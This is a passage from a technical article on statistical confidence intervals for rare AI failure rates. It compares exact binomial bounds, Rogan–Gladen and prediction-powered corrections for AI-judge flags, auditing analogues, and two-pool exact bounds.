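The 95% is the method's coverage (how often its intervals would contain the true rate over repeated audits), not the probability that the true rate is below 0.50%. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, where they derive the same formula for a detector's false alerts.

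As an extreme case, suppose a company audits many systems with 600 checks each, and every system has a true failure rate of 0.6%. About 2.7% of the audits find no failures and give an upper bound of 0.50%, which is below the true rate. The rest find at least one failure and give a bound of 0.79% or more, which is correct. The method is therefore right in 97.3% of audits, more than the 95% it is designed for, but it is wrong for every system with a clean audit. To know how likely a system's failure rate is to be below 0.50% after a clean audit, the company would need to know how common bad systems were before the audits.

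A bound of 0.498% allows up to about 4,980 failures across the full million conversations, which actually contain 750. The bound therefore doesn't predict that no failures will follow, as Mandap and colleagues also note.

The derivation also assumes that the operator fixed the number of checks in advance and that the draws were independent. An operator who keeps checking until a long run without failures appears needs a different formula.

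### Simulations on AI evaluation data

Two papers from September 2026 tested these intervals for AI evaluation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduced evalstats, a Python package that picks a statistical method for the user, and ran simulations to decide which methods it should pick. For yes-or-no scores, the simulations used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98% and samples of 15 to 100 items, with 2,000 simulated samples for each combination. All the intervals had 95% nominal coverage.

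| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Coverage at 15 items | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 18.3 |
| t-interval | 83.7% | 16.6% | 72.2% | 20.5 |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 18.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% | 20.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 23.0 |

The t-interval is the Wald interval with a slightly larger multiplier, so it is also 0 to 0 when an audit finds no failures. The bootstrap, often recommended because it assumes so little, repeatedly resamples the audited items and measures how much the estimate varies. Resampling an audit with no failures can only produce more audits with no failures, so this interval is 0 to 0 too. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items and makes Wilson the package's default for a single proportion.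 The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method, did about as well as Wilson.

The lowest pass rate in these simulations is 2%, about 27 times the failure rate in the shared example. However, coverage depends mostly on the expected number of events, and 15 items at 2% have an expected count of 0.3, close to the 0.45 in an audit of 600 at 0.075%. For rare failures, the lowest coverage is more relevant than the average, because most of the twelve pass rates are far from zero. Only Clopper–Pearson's lowest coverage is at least 95%. Its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average.

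The second paper, *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), tests whether models do better on a benchmark question in its published wording than in fresh rewordings. It measures this difference rather than a failure rate, giving each question a score between −1 and 1. In a sparse population, most scores are zero, so the population resembles a pool of mostly harmless outputs.

They simulated 2,000 audits in each of 36 settings, and the Wald interval's coverage ranged from 91.5% to 95.75%. The worst setting was a 50-item audit of a sparse population of 1,000. To rule out simulation noise, they then enumerated every possible sample for that case and weighted each by its exact probability. Coverage was 91.3% with 50 items, 94.7% with 200, and 95.0% with 500.

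Coverage that falls four points short is much better than the 39% calculated above, but Opoku and Banahene still adopted a strict rule. If an audit has fewer than 200 items, or fewer than 30 with a nonzero score, the main result must be an interval that holds for any distribution of scores. At a failure rate of 0.075%, people would have to check about 40,000 outputs to expect 30 failures, so the rule would apply to virtually every audit of rare failures.

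However, their replacement interval is wider than necessary for yes-or-no verdicts. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that scores have a minimum and a maximum. If an audit labels 600 outputs as harmful or harmless and finds none harmful, the one-sided version gives an upper bound of 5.0%, ten times the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. There are few alternatives when scores can take many values, but the number of harmful outputs in a random sample follows a binomial distribution, which Clopper–Pearson uses to provide the same kind of guarantee.

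### The dispute over conservatism

Many statisticians nevertheless advise against the exact interval. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice for practical use, because its coverage can be well above 95% unless n is quite large. They prefer the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40 observations and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that most of the methodological literature agrees with them, but that analysts still widely use exact intervals.

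The advice to use Agresti–Coull does not hold for rare failures. When 600 checks find no failures, the method adds two invented ones, which moves the centre of the interval to 0.33%, over four times the true rate, and the upper limit to 0.79%. The exact interval, supposedly too wide, has an upper limit of 0.61%. Wilson's two-sided upper limit, 0.64%, is also higher than the exact one.

Brown and colleagues consider the exact interval a poor choice "unless strict adherence" to the stated coverage is required, and much of the dispute is about whether it is. The critics judge a method by its coverage averaged over many possible true rates, so dips below 95% at some rates cancel peaks above it at others. That makes sense for a researcher who will estimate hundreds of different proportions over a career.

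*Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) recommends Clopper–Pearson for strongly regulated settings such as clinical trials, and a compromise called mid-p for almost all others. In a regulated setting, a protocol fixes the proportion to test against and largely fixes the sample size. Only one point on the coverage curve then matters, so dips in coverage no longer average out.

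Mid-p works like Clopper–Pearson but counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail. The upper limit solves

P(fewer than k failures) + ½ × P(exactly k failures) = 0.025

and the lower limit mirrors it. The reason for the half is that failures come in whole numbers. An exact method has to include the whole probability of the observed count, which makes its tails too heavy on average. Counting half of it brings the average coverage close to 95%, at the price of dips below that level for some rates. In a comment published with the paper by Brown and colleagues, Agresti and Coull describe an interval based on the mid-p idea as a practical, "nearly gold standard" choice. The limits are also very close to those of the Jeffreys interval.

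For one failure in 600 checks, mid-p gives 0.008% to 0.82%, compared with 0.004% to 0.93% for Clopper–Pearson. That is a useful saving for someone who wants an estimate. For a clean audit and a one-sided 95% bound, the mid-p equation becomes

½ × (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.10^(1/n)

which gives 0.38% for 600 checks instead of 0.50%. But this is exactly the formula for the exact 90% bound. A system failing at just above 0.38% would pass such an audit 10% of the time, double the advertised risk.

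To certify a failure rate below 0.5%, a developer needs 598 checks with no failures under the exact method, but only 460 under mid-p. With 460 checks, a system that fails at exactly 0.5% has a 10% chance of being certified, compared with 5% for 598 checks. A regulator might accept the higher risk, but the developer should then call the result a 90% bound.

No method can give a lower upper bound from a clean audit than the exact method does and keep the same guarantee. Suppose a method gave a bound of 0.45% for 600 clean checks. A system failing at 0.47% would have a clean audit about 6% of the time, and the bound would be wrong each time, so the method's coverage at that rate would be below 95%. The same argument rules out any fixed bound below 0.498%. The exact methods that Brown and colleagues rightly call better than Clopper–Pearson shorten two-sided intervals, partly by dividing the permitted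 error unequally between the ends. A one-sided bound already puts all of that error at one end, so it can't be tightened this way.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises the more serious objection that conservative upper bounds can backfire when used in a further prediction or decision, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose two systems have the same true failure rate, and an operator finds no failures in 600 checks of the first and 3,000 checks of the second. The upper bounds are 0.50% and 0.10%. If the operator assigns safety staff in proportion to the bounds, the first system gets five times as many only because people checked fewer of its outputs. For such decisions, the operator should start from the numbers of checks and failures rather than the bound.

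## Why standard corrections for flagger error fail at low rates

An audit that ignores the flags wastes information, because the flagger has labeled all 1,000,000 conversations and people have read only 600. Two standard corrections use the flags. The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts the flag rate for the flagger's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adjusts it by the average flagger error found in the audit. Both remove most or all of the bias in the raw flag rate. But their usual confidence intervals are reliable only if people have found enough flagger errors to judge how much the estimate varies, and at a failure rate of 0.075%, they often find none in a few hundred checks.

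### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Harmless outputs that the flagger marks are false flags, and the false-flag rate is 1 − specificity. If the failure rate is p, then

flag rate = sensitivity × p + false-flag rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the flag rate is 0.2%, the false-flag rate is 0.14% and the sensitivity is 80%. The formula gives (0.2% − 0.14%) / (80% − 0.14%) = 0.075%, which is the true rate.

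The correction is unreliable because its numerator is a small difference between two small numbers. If the operator assumed a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 0.086%, which is a tolerable error, but assuming a specificity of 99.80% instead of 99.86% would make the corrected rate zero.

Measuring specificity that precisely takes far more labels than most operators have. Suppose the flagger marks none of 500 conversations known to be harmless. The exact 95% upper bound on its false-flag rate is then 0.6%, three times the flag rate, so all 2,000 flags could be false and the system might have no failures at all. A flagger with a false-flag rate of 0.2%, equal to the flag rate, would leave all 500 unmarked 37% of the time.

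The table gives the possible results for the example's flagger, assuming that the operator somehow knows its sensitivity exactly.

| False flags among 500 | Chance | Estimated false-flag rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 35% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.4% | −0.25% |
| 3 or more | 3% | 0.6% or more | −0.50% or lower |

These results average about 0.075%, but none is close to it. Their typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.21 percentage points, while the uncorrected flag rate is off by only 0.125. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 result by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner that the correction can increase the overall error in this way. In the example, the correction becomes more accurate than the raw flag rate at about 1,400 harmless conversations. Reducing its standard error to half the failure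 rate takes about 15,600.

Negative rates are impossible, so analysts often replace them with zero. This biases the correction because negative results no longer offset the 0.25%, and the average rises to 0.124%. A clipped zero also looks like evidence that the system is safe, but it only means that the estimated false-flag rate was at least as high as the flag rate. Negative results occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. For its film data, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

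### Where the known failures come from

The formula also needs the flagger's sensitivity, which people can measure only on known failures. A random audit of 600 contains no failures 64% of the time, and the estimated sensitivity is then zero divided by zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this in their main simulation by giving the judge 100 labelled items of each true class. At the example's failure rate, finding 100 failures would take about 133,000 random checks. An operator could instead use failures from deliberate attempts to break the system. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when failures are much more common in the labelled set than in real traffic. PPI does not stay valid in that case.

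Standard corrections assume that the flagger has the same sensitivity and specificity on the data being corrected as on the data used to measure them. When failures are rare, specificity has to match to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and AI judges vary by much more than that. Fiedler tested two judges on two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying a single correction to both models put the first 33 percentage points behind the second, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, when it was actually 4.8 points ahead.

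Lee and colleagues offer an interval that remains valid when people find no false flags. It adds one invented correct result and one invented error to the counts behind both sensitivity and specificity, so neither can appear to be known perfectly. With 500 harmless conversations, none of them flagged, and 100 failures, of which the flagger caught 80, their 95% interval is 0 to 0.49%, which contains the true rate. But checking 600 random conversations and finding no failures gives an exact interval of 0 to 0.61% without a flagger or 100 known failures.

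Lee and colleagues also derive a condition for when the correction gives a more precise estimate than a random audit with the same number of labels. The example falls far short of that condition, and its corrected estimate has about 3.2 times the variance of the random audit's estimate.

### When nothing is flagged

If the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the formula is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative whatever the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case for an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

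An AI judge scored each conversation for quality, but the gate did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed every one. A gate like this has zero sensitivity to quality defects. If its specificity is 100%, the correction divides by zero.

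Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flag rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without separate human data. They also show that if the gate had flagged 10% of conversations, the formula would give a true defect rate between 29% and 56%. Those figures are only illustrative, because they assumed a value for specificity, and they measured sensitivity on recurring patterns of defects instead of individual defects.

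Defects were common in that system, but when failures are rare, even a properly connected flagger will sometimes mark nothing. The example's flagger would mark nothing in about 14% of logs of 1,000 conversations.

### Prediction-powered inference

PPI does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. For a failure rate, the operator starts from the flag rate over all outputs. People then check a random audit of n outputs and score each one: +1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false flag, and 0 if the flagger was right. The estimate is

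PPI estimate = flag rate + (missed failures − false flags) / n

where both counts come from the audit. Over many audits, the second term averages to the difference between the failure rate and the flag rate, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the flagger is. In the example there are 150 missed failures and 1,400 false flags per million conversations. The average correction is −0.125 percentage points, which takes 0.2% to 0.075%.

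For the interval, let f be the flag rate, N the number of outputs with flags, and s² the variance of the scores in the audit. The usual 95% interval is

PPI estimate ± 1.96 × √( f(1 − f)/N + s²/n )

The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in which N outputs the operator had, and it is tiny with a million outputs. Nearly all the uncertainty should come from the second term, but if people find no flagger errors, every score is 0 and so is s².

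With 1,550 flagger errors per million, the chance of finding none in 600 random checks is 0.99845^600, or 39%. These are the most likely results:

| Flagger errors found | Chance | Estimate | Nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.200% | 0.191% to 0.209% (misses) |
| One false flag | 33% | 0.033% | −0.29% to 0.36% |
| Two false flags | 14% | −0.133% | −0.59% to 0.33% |
| One missed failure | 4% | 0.367% | 0.04% to 0.69% |
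| One of each | 3% | 0.200% | −0.26% to 0.66% |

In the first row, the operator reports 0.2% plus or minus 0.009%, which looks extremely precise but is nearly three times the true rate. If the operator wants the rate for these million conversations only, the first term under the root disappears too, and the interval is the single point 0.2%. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in about 60.5% of audits, and almost all the misses come from audits that found no flagger error.

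This flagger makes more false flags than misses, so the collapsed interval overstates the failure rate. With a more cautious flagger, the interval would understate the rate, which is more dangerous. Suppose the flagger marks only 60 conversations, all of them harmful, and misses the other 690 failures. In 66% of audits, people would find no flagger error, and the interval would be 0.006% plus or minus 0.0015%, even though the true rate is more than twelve times that estimate.

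### Tuning the weight on the flags

PPI can also be less precise than a plain audit, which ignores the flags. A plain audit estimates how often failures occur, while PPI estimates how often flagger errors occur, and in the example there are twice as many flagger errors as failures. With 600 random checks, the true standard error is 0.161 percentage points for PPI and 0.112 for the plain audit.

PPI++, a refinement from the same research group, deals with this by multiplying every flag by a weight w:

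PPI++ estimate = audit failure rate + w × (overall flag rate − audit flag rate)

A weight of 0 ignores the flags and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. When there are far more flagged outputs than audited ones, the weight that gives the most precise estimate is the covariance between flags and human verdicts divided by the variance of the flags. This weight is about 0.30 in the example, almost the same as the flagger's precision, and it lowers the standard error to 0.097 percentage points. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of labels saved is roughly the share of variation in the human verdicts that the predictions explain, which is 24% here.

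The operator has to estimate the best weight, w, from the audit. If the audit contains no failures, the estimated covariance is zero, so w and the failure rate estimate are also zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. PPI++ then reduces to the Wald interval. This happens in 64% of audits of 600, so tuning makes the estimate more precise on average but produces zero-width intervals more often.

Eyre and Madras (2024) warned early, in *Regression for the Mean*, that tuning with few labels can increase error. They estimated how often language models refuse a request, using the refusal rate among more than 50,000 human-labelled responses as the true rate. In each of 350 trials, they drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled responses, then compared the methods' errors. PPI++ cut the error of human labels alone by about 30% for some models but increased it by as much as 20% for others.

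They suspect the cause is low variance in the classifier's outputs. That variance is in the denominator of the weight, so when it is small, chance errors in the covariance produce large errors in the weight. For yes-or-no flags the variance is f(1 − f), which is at most 0.25 and is only 0.002 in the example. Their main remedy, ridge regression, adds a constant to the denominator to keep the weight small. Where PPI++ had done worse than human labels alone, ridge regression did about 10% better than human labels alone. It does not help after an audit with no failures, because the numerator is still zero.

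Later work has mostly judged whether labels are scarce by how many items people check. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* relies largely on the normal approximation and reports noticeable departures from its formulas with fewer than 20 labelled items. An audit of 600 items has 30 times that many labels, but the expected number of failures among them is only 0.45.

### The same estimator in accounting

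Accountants ran into this collapse decades before PPI had a name. A company's books give a recorded value for every item, just as a flagger gives a verdict on every output. An auditor can find the correct value for only a sample. The auditors' difference estimator takes the average recorded value and subtracts the average error in the sample:

average correct value = average recorded value − average of (recorded − correct) in the sample

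Replacing recorded values with flags and correct values with human verdicts gives the PPI estimate exactly. Lee and colleagues list the PPI estimator as the "difference estimator".

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes the same collapse when a sample contains no errors. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells pointed out the problem in 1963 and helped devise a bound that does not use the normal approximation.

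In 1975 Neter and Loebbecke measured how bad the normal intervals were. They built test populations from four real sets of accounts, and randomly removed errors to produce lower error rates. From each population they drew 600 random samples of 100 items and calculated how often the interval contained the true total. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, reproduces the results. For the difference estimator, with a nominal coverage of 95.4%, they were:

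| Population | 0.5% in error | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company, customer debts | 30.5% | 37.3% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Medium-size manufacturer, inventory | 31.2% | 41.8% | 82.3% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Medium-size manufacturer, customer debts | 23.3% | 36.8% | 73.7% | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| Large manufacturer, customer debts | 21.2% | 30.0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 74.8% |

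At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 100 contains no errors about 61% of the time. For those samples, the interval implies that the books are exactly right, so its coverage can't exceed about 39%. Samples with one error account for much of the remaining shortfall, because if that error is small, the method estimates that all the errors are small. Dividing the items into twenty groups by recorded value didn't solve the problem, as coverage at the lowest error rate was still between 7.5% and 31.3%.

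In the last two populations every error was an overstatement, and coverage stayed poor even when samples contained ten errors on average. Frost and Tamura studied this one-sided case in 1987 with simulated overstatements of varying size. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports how often the true error was above the upper end of a 95% interval, which should happen 2.5% of the time. The result depended almost entirely on the expected number of errors in the sample. When that number was eight, the true error was above the interval 14.0% of the time with 50 items and a 16% error rate, and 14.4% of the time with 800 items and a 1% error rate.

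Flagger errors are easier to handle than accounting errors because every missed failure counts the same. The last column below gives the corresponding Poisson probability for errors of equal size. The Poisson distribution closely approximates the binomial for rare events.

| Expected errors in the sample | Above the upper end, varying sizes | Above the upper end, equal sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 61% |
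| 1 | 48% | 37% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 21–22% | 9% |
| 8 | 14% | 10% |
| 16 | 10% | 4% |
| 32 | 7% | 4% |

The last column doesn't fall steadily, but an expected count below about 10 still leaves several times the intended risk.

### What the tests on AI judges covered

Recent papers on AI judges report good coverage for these corrections, but tested them on data with many judge errors. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI, PPI++ and related methods in 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. All the corrected intervals had coverage close to or above the nominal 90%. The Rogan–Gladen intervals tended to be too wide, and with the least accurate judge they were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than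 the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect.

The true rates in those simulations ranged from 10% to 90%. Lee and colleagues tested rates from 0% to 100% in five-point steps and found coverage close to 95% throughout, even at zero.

| Test | True rate | Human labels | Expected judge errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 10% to 90% | 20 to 200 | 4 to 80 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0 to 100% | 200 | 40 |
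| Shared example, random audit | 0.075% | 600 | 0.93 |

The last column shows why Lee and colleagues had no trouble with a true rate of zero. Their judge wrongly approved 30% of incorrect answers, so 100 labelled incorrect answers contained about 30 such mistakes, enough to measure the judge's error rate fairly well. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the chance of seeing no judge error was only about 1%, even with 20 labels and the most accurate judge. The good coverage they found therefore doesn't carry over to an audit with a 39% chance of seeing none. Their intervals also use a log transformation that is undefined when the estimate is zero or negative, as the PPI estimate is in about 19% of the example's audits.

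Fiedler's simulations and tests concern model accuracy on benchmark questions, which is also far from the rare-failure case. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J as a warning sign, because a small J makes the Rogan–Gladen denominator small and the corrected estimate unstable. Reporting J is good advice for benchmarks, but it would not reveal the problem here. The example's flagger has a J of 0.80, compared with a maximum of 0.67 among the judges in Fiedler's main case study, yet its correction fails because the numerator is small.

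Two other papers set out to estimate or test an AI system's failure rate directly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, using the judge's estimated error rates:

flag-rate limit = false-flag rate + (sensitivity − false-flag rate) × failure-rate limit

Suppose the operator wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With the flagger's true error rates, the converted limit is 0.22%, and the observed flag rate of 0.20% is below it. If the operator instead measures the false-flag rate on 500 harmless conversations and finds no false flags, the converted limit is 0.08%. Finding one false flag among the 500 would raise the limit to 0.28%, a change of 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the failure rate the operator is testing for.

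*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate and both judge error rates together by maximum likelihood, using known bounds on the error rates. The bounds help only if they are tight compared with the flag rate. For example, if 0.2% of outputs are flagged and the operator knows that the sensitivity is 80% and the false-flag rate is below 1%, the failure rate could still be anything from 0 to 0.25%.

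### When to trust the corrections

When failures and flagger errors are common, using the corrections is still much better than using raw verdicts. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots whose true win rates were between 45% and 52%. In some cases, intervals from uncorrected AI verdicts never contained the true rate. PPI++ had close to its nominal coverage on the same data.

The gain in precision can also be large. Suppose 10% of outputs are failures and the flagger has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. A random audit of 600 outputs will contain about 11 false flags and 6 missed failures. PPI then gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the audit alone. Without flags, the audit would need more than 1,900 outputs to get the same width.

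A reasonable rule is to use the normal-approximation interval only if the audit should contain at least 20 false flags and at least 20 missed failures. When errors are all the same size and the expected count is 20, the true count is above the interval's upper end about 4% of the time, which is tolerable. The audit in the last paragraph falls short, so its interval is only approximate. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the same counts apply to the labelled sets, and the gap between the flag rate and the false-flag rate should also be several times its standard error. An operator who doesn't know the flagger's error rates can't calculate expected counts, but can use the observed counts instead. In the example, it would take about 14,000 random checks to find 20 false flags and about 133,000 to find 20 missed failures.

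False flags and missed failures need separate counts because a large number of one can hide the absence of the other. This matters most when auditors sample the flagged and unflagged pools separately. In the example's split audit, they find 140 false flags but no missed failures. Because of that zero, the normal approximation assigns no uncertainty to the unflagged pool, and the interval's width comes entirely from the flagged pool. The interval runs from 0.047% to 0.073%, just below the true rate of 0.075%.

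Over repeated split audits, this interval contains the true rate only about four times in ten. It could also be much further off. If the flagger had missed 1,500 failures instead of 150, people would still find none in 55% of audits, and the operator could report the same interval when the true rate was 0.21%. An exact method avoids this by replacing the estimate of zero failures in the unflagged pool with an upper bound on how many that pool could contain.

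## Exact intervals that combine flags and human labels

An operator can bound the failure rate in each pool exactly and then add the two bounds, because the operator knows how large each pool is. In the example,

failure rate = 0.002 × flagged-pool rate + 0.998 × unflagged-pool rate

The weights are known, so only the two pool rates are uncertain. We estimate each rate from a simple random sample with yes-or-no verdicts, the kind of data the Clopper–Pearson bound was designed for.

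### The two-pool bound

The method has four steps:

1. Before the audit, divide the 5% error allowance between the two pools.
2. Check a random sample from each pool and count the failures.
3. Compute a one-sided exact upper bound for each pool, with that pool's part of the allowance as the permitted error.
4. Multiply each bound by the pool's weight and add the results.

The total can be too low only if at least one of the two bounds is too low. The chance of that is at most the sum of the two parts of the allowance, which is 5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use the same argument to combine any number of groups, each with its own sample size and part of the allowance.

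Suppose the operator splits the allowance evenly between the two pools. With 60 failures in 200 checks, the 97.5% upper bound for the flagged pool is 36.9%, which contributes 0.002 × 36.9% = 0.074%. With no failures in 400 checks, the bound for the unflagged pool is 1 − 0.025^(1/400) = 0.918%, which contributes 0.916%. The total is 0.99%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the unflagged pool.

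Splitting the allowance evenly is inefficient here. A stricter bound on the flagged pool adds almost nothing to the overall bound, because the operator multiplies it by 0.002. The table shows other splits.

| Allowance, flagged / unflagged | Flagged-pool bound | Unflagged-pool bound | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% / 2.5% | 36.9% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| 0.5% / 4.5% | 39.0% | 0.77% | 0.85% |
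| 0.1% / 4.9% | 40.8% | 0.75% | 0.83% |
| 0 / 5% | 100% | 0.75% | 0.94% |

In the last row, the operator ignores the 200 checks of flagged conversations and assumes that all 2,000 flagged conversations are harmful. This still gives a smaller bound than the even split. The operator has to choose the split before seeing any verdicts, because trying several and reporting the smallest bound would void the 5% guarantee.

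For the lower bound, the operator can assign the whole 5% error probability to the flagged pool and count missed failures as zero. The exact lower bound on the flagged pool's failure rate is 24.7%, or about 493 failures, which gives a lower bound of 0.049% on the overall failure rate. The estimate of the overall rate is 0.06%, and the upper bound is 0.85%. Each bound is correct in at least 95% of audits, and both are correct in at least 90%.

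Adding bounds is slightly conservative, because the total can still be right when one of the two bounds is wrong. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) adapts a less conservative interval for weighted samples. It adds one invented failure with the largest weight in the sample, which in the example is that of an unflagged conversation standing for 2,495 others. The upper bound is then a quantile of a gamma distribution matched to the adjusted estimate and its variance. With 5% permitted error, the example's bound is 0.80%. Simulations support this interval's coverage, whereas the summed bound's coverage follows from the argument above.

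### Why the flags hardly lower the upper bound

For an upper bound alone, 600 random checks are usually better. They find at most one failure 93% of the time, which gives a bound of 0.50% or 0.79%, compared with 0.85% from the split audit. The split audit's bound is more predictable, because its 400 checks of unflagged cases find no failures 94% of the time. If they find one, the bound rises to 1.29%.

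Checking more flagged conversations would not change the bound much. Suppose people checked all 2,000 and found exactly 600 failures. That pool would have no uncertainty left, so the operator could give the whole allowance to the unflagged pool. The bound would then be 0.06% + 0.745%, or 0.80%.

The flags could lower the upper bound substantially only by making the unflagged pool much smaller. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Reaching the same bound on missed items requires 300 clean checks of the unselected sentences or 431 of randomly chosen ones. This 30% reduction equals the share of sentences that the filter selected. The flagger in the conversation example marks only 0.2% of conversations, so certifying that missed failures make up less than 0.5% of all conversations requires 597 clean checks of the unflagged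 pool, compared with 598 of randomly chosen conversations.

Splitting the audit improves the lower bound and the estimate far more. A random audit that finds no failures gives zero for both, while the split audit gives a lower bound of 493 failures.

The same two samples also give an exact lower bound on the flagger's sensitivity. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate it by dividing the lower bound on failures caught by the sum of that bound and the upper bound on failures missed. In their example, 100 of 500 selected sentences and none of 300 unselected sentences are relevant, so they can certify a sensitivity of at least 85.3%. In the shared example, splitting the allowance evenly gives a lower bound of 0.0475% / (0.0475% + 0.916%), or about 5%, far below the true sensitivity of 80%.

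### When the outputs are a fixed set

If the operator wants the number of failures in these particular million conversations, the exact distribution is the hypergeometric, because nobody checks the same conversation twice. For a pool of N outputs that contains m failures, the chance that n checks find none is

C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

The upper bound is the largest m for which the chance of finding no more failures than people found is at least the pool's part of the allowance. With 4.5% for the unflagged pool, this lowers the bound on missed failures from 7,707 to 7,705. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari find a similarly small reduction, from 856 missed items to 853, for 300 clean checks in a pool of 70,000.

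The correction matters more when people read a sizeable share of a pool. They checked a tenth of the flagged pool, where the correction lowers the upper bound (with 0.5% of the allowance) from about 780 failures to about 770. Once people have read the whole pool, the hypergeometric bound equals the number of failures they found. The binomial bound would still leave a margin, because it describes the process that produced the pool rather than the pool itself.

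An operator who wants a rate for future traffic should therefore use the binomial version. The pool weights are then estimates too, so part of the allowance must cover their uncertainty. With a million conversations this changes little, because the flagged share varies by chance by only about 0.009 percentage points either way.

### Error rates from a separate calibration set

Some operators have not audited their current traffic. They have a count of flagged outputs, and they have measured the flagger's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set of known failures and known harmless outputs. Epidemiologists face the same problem in surveys of rare diseases and have worked out exact intervals for it.

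Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test*, use a technique called test inversion. It goes through candidate values for the true rate and keeps those that the data cannot rule out. In the terms used here, the steps are:

1. Compute 99.9% intervals for the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.
2. For a candidate failure rate, list the combinations of those three quantities, all within their intervals, that would produce it under the Rogan–Gladen formula.
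3. For each combination, simulate many studies of the same size. Record how often the corrected estimate lands at least as far from the candidate, measured in standard errors, as the real estimate did.
4. Take the highest of these frequencies, and keep the candidate if it is at least 4.7%.

Taking the highest frequency makes the interval safe, because the method discards a failure rate only if no plausible pair of error rates makes it consistent with the data. The threshold is 4.7% instead of 5% because the three intervals in the first step together have up to a 0.3% chance of missing a true value. Computing one interval takes about half a minute on a desktop computer.

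Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated surveys per setting, each with 3,330 people. The true rate was 1.2%, and the test's sensitivity was 83%. The calibration set had 157 positive samples and 371 negative ones. Each cell gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval and, in brackets, its average width in percentage points.

| True specificity | Test inversion | Normal approximation | Bootstrap |
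|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 98.2% (2.8) | 94.4% (3.7) | 94.4% (2.8) |
| 99.0% | 97.6% (2.3) | 93.2% (2.7) | 92.8% (2.2) |
| 99.6% | 98.2% (1.9) | 88.6% (1.7) | 89.8% (1.6) |
| 100% | 98.2% (1.5) | 94.8% (0.8) | 96.2% (0.8) |

Small counts explain the third row. At a specificity of 99.6%, the 371 negative samples contain 1.5 false positives on average and none 23% of the time. With 3,324 negative samples, all the methods did reasonably well. The coverage of test inversion fell to 93.2% in one of those settings, presumably because the simulation used a finite grid and a limited number of draws. Its guarantee assumes no such numerical error, which a finer grid and more draws would reduce.

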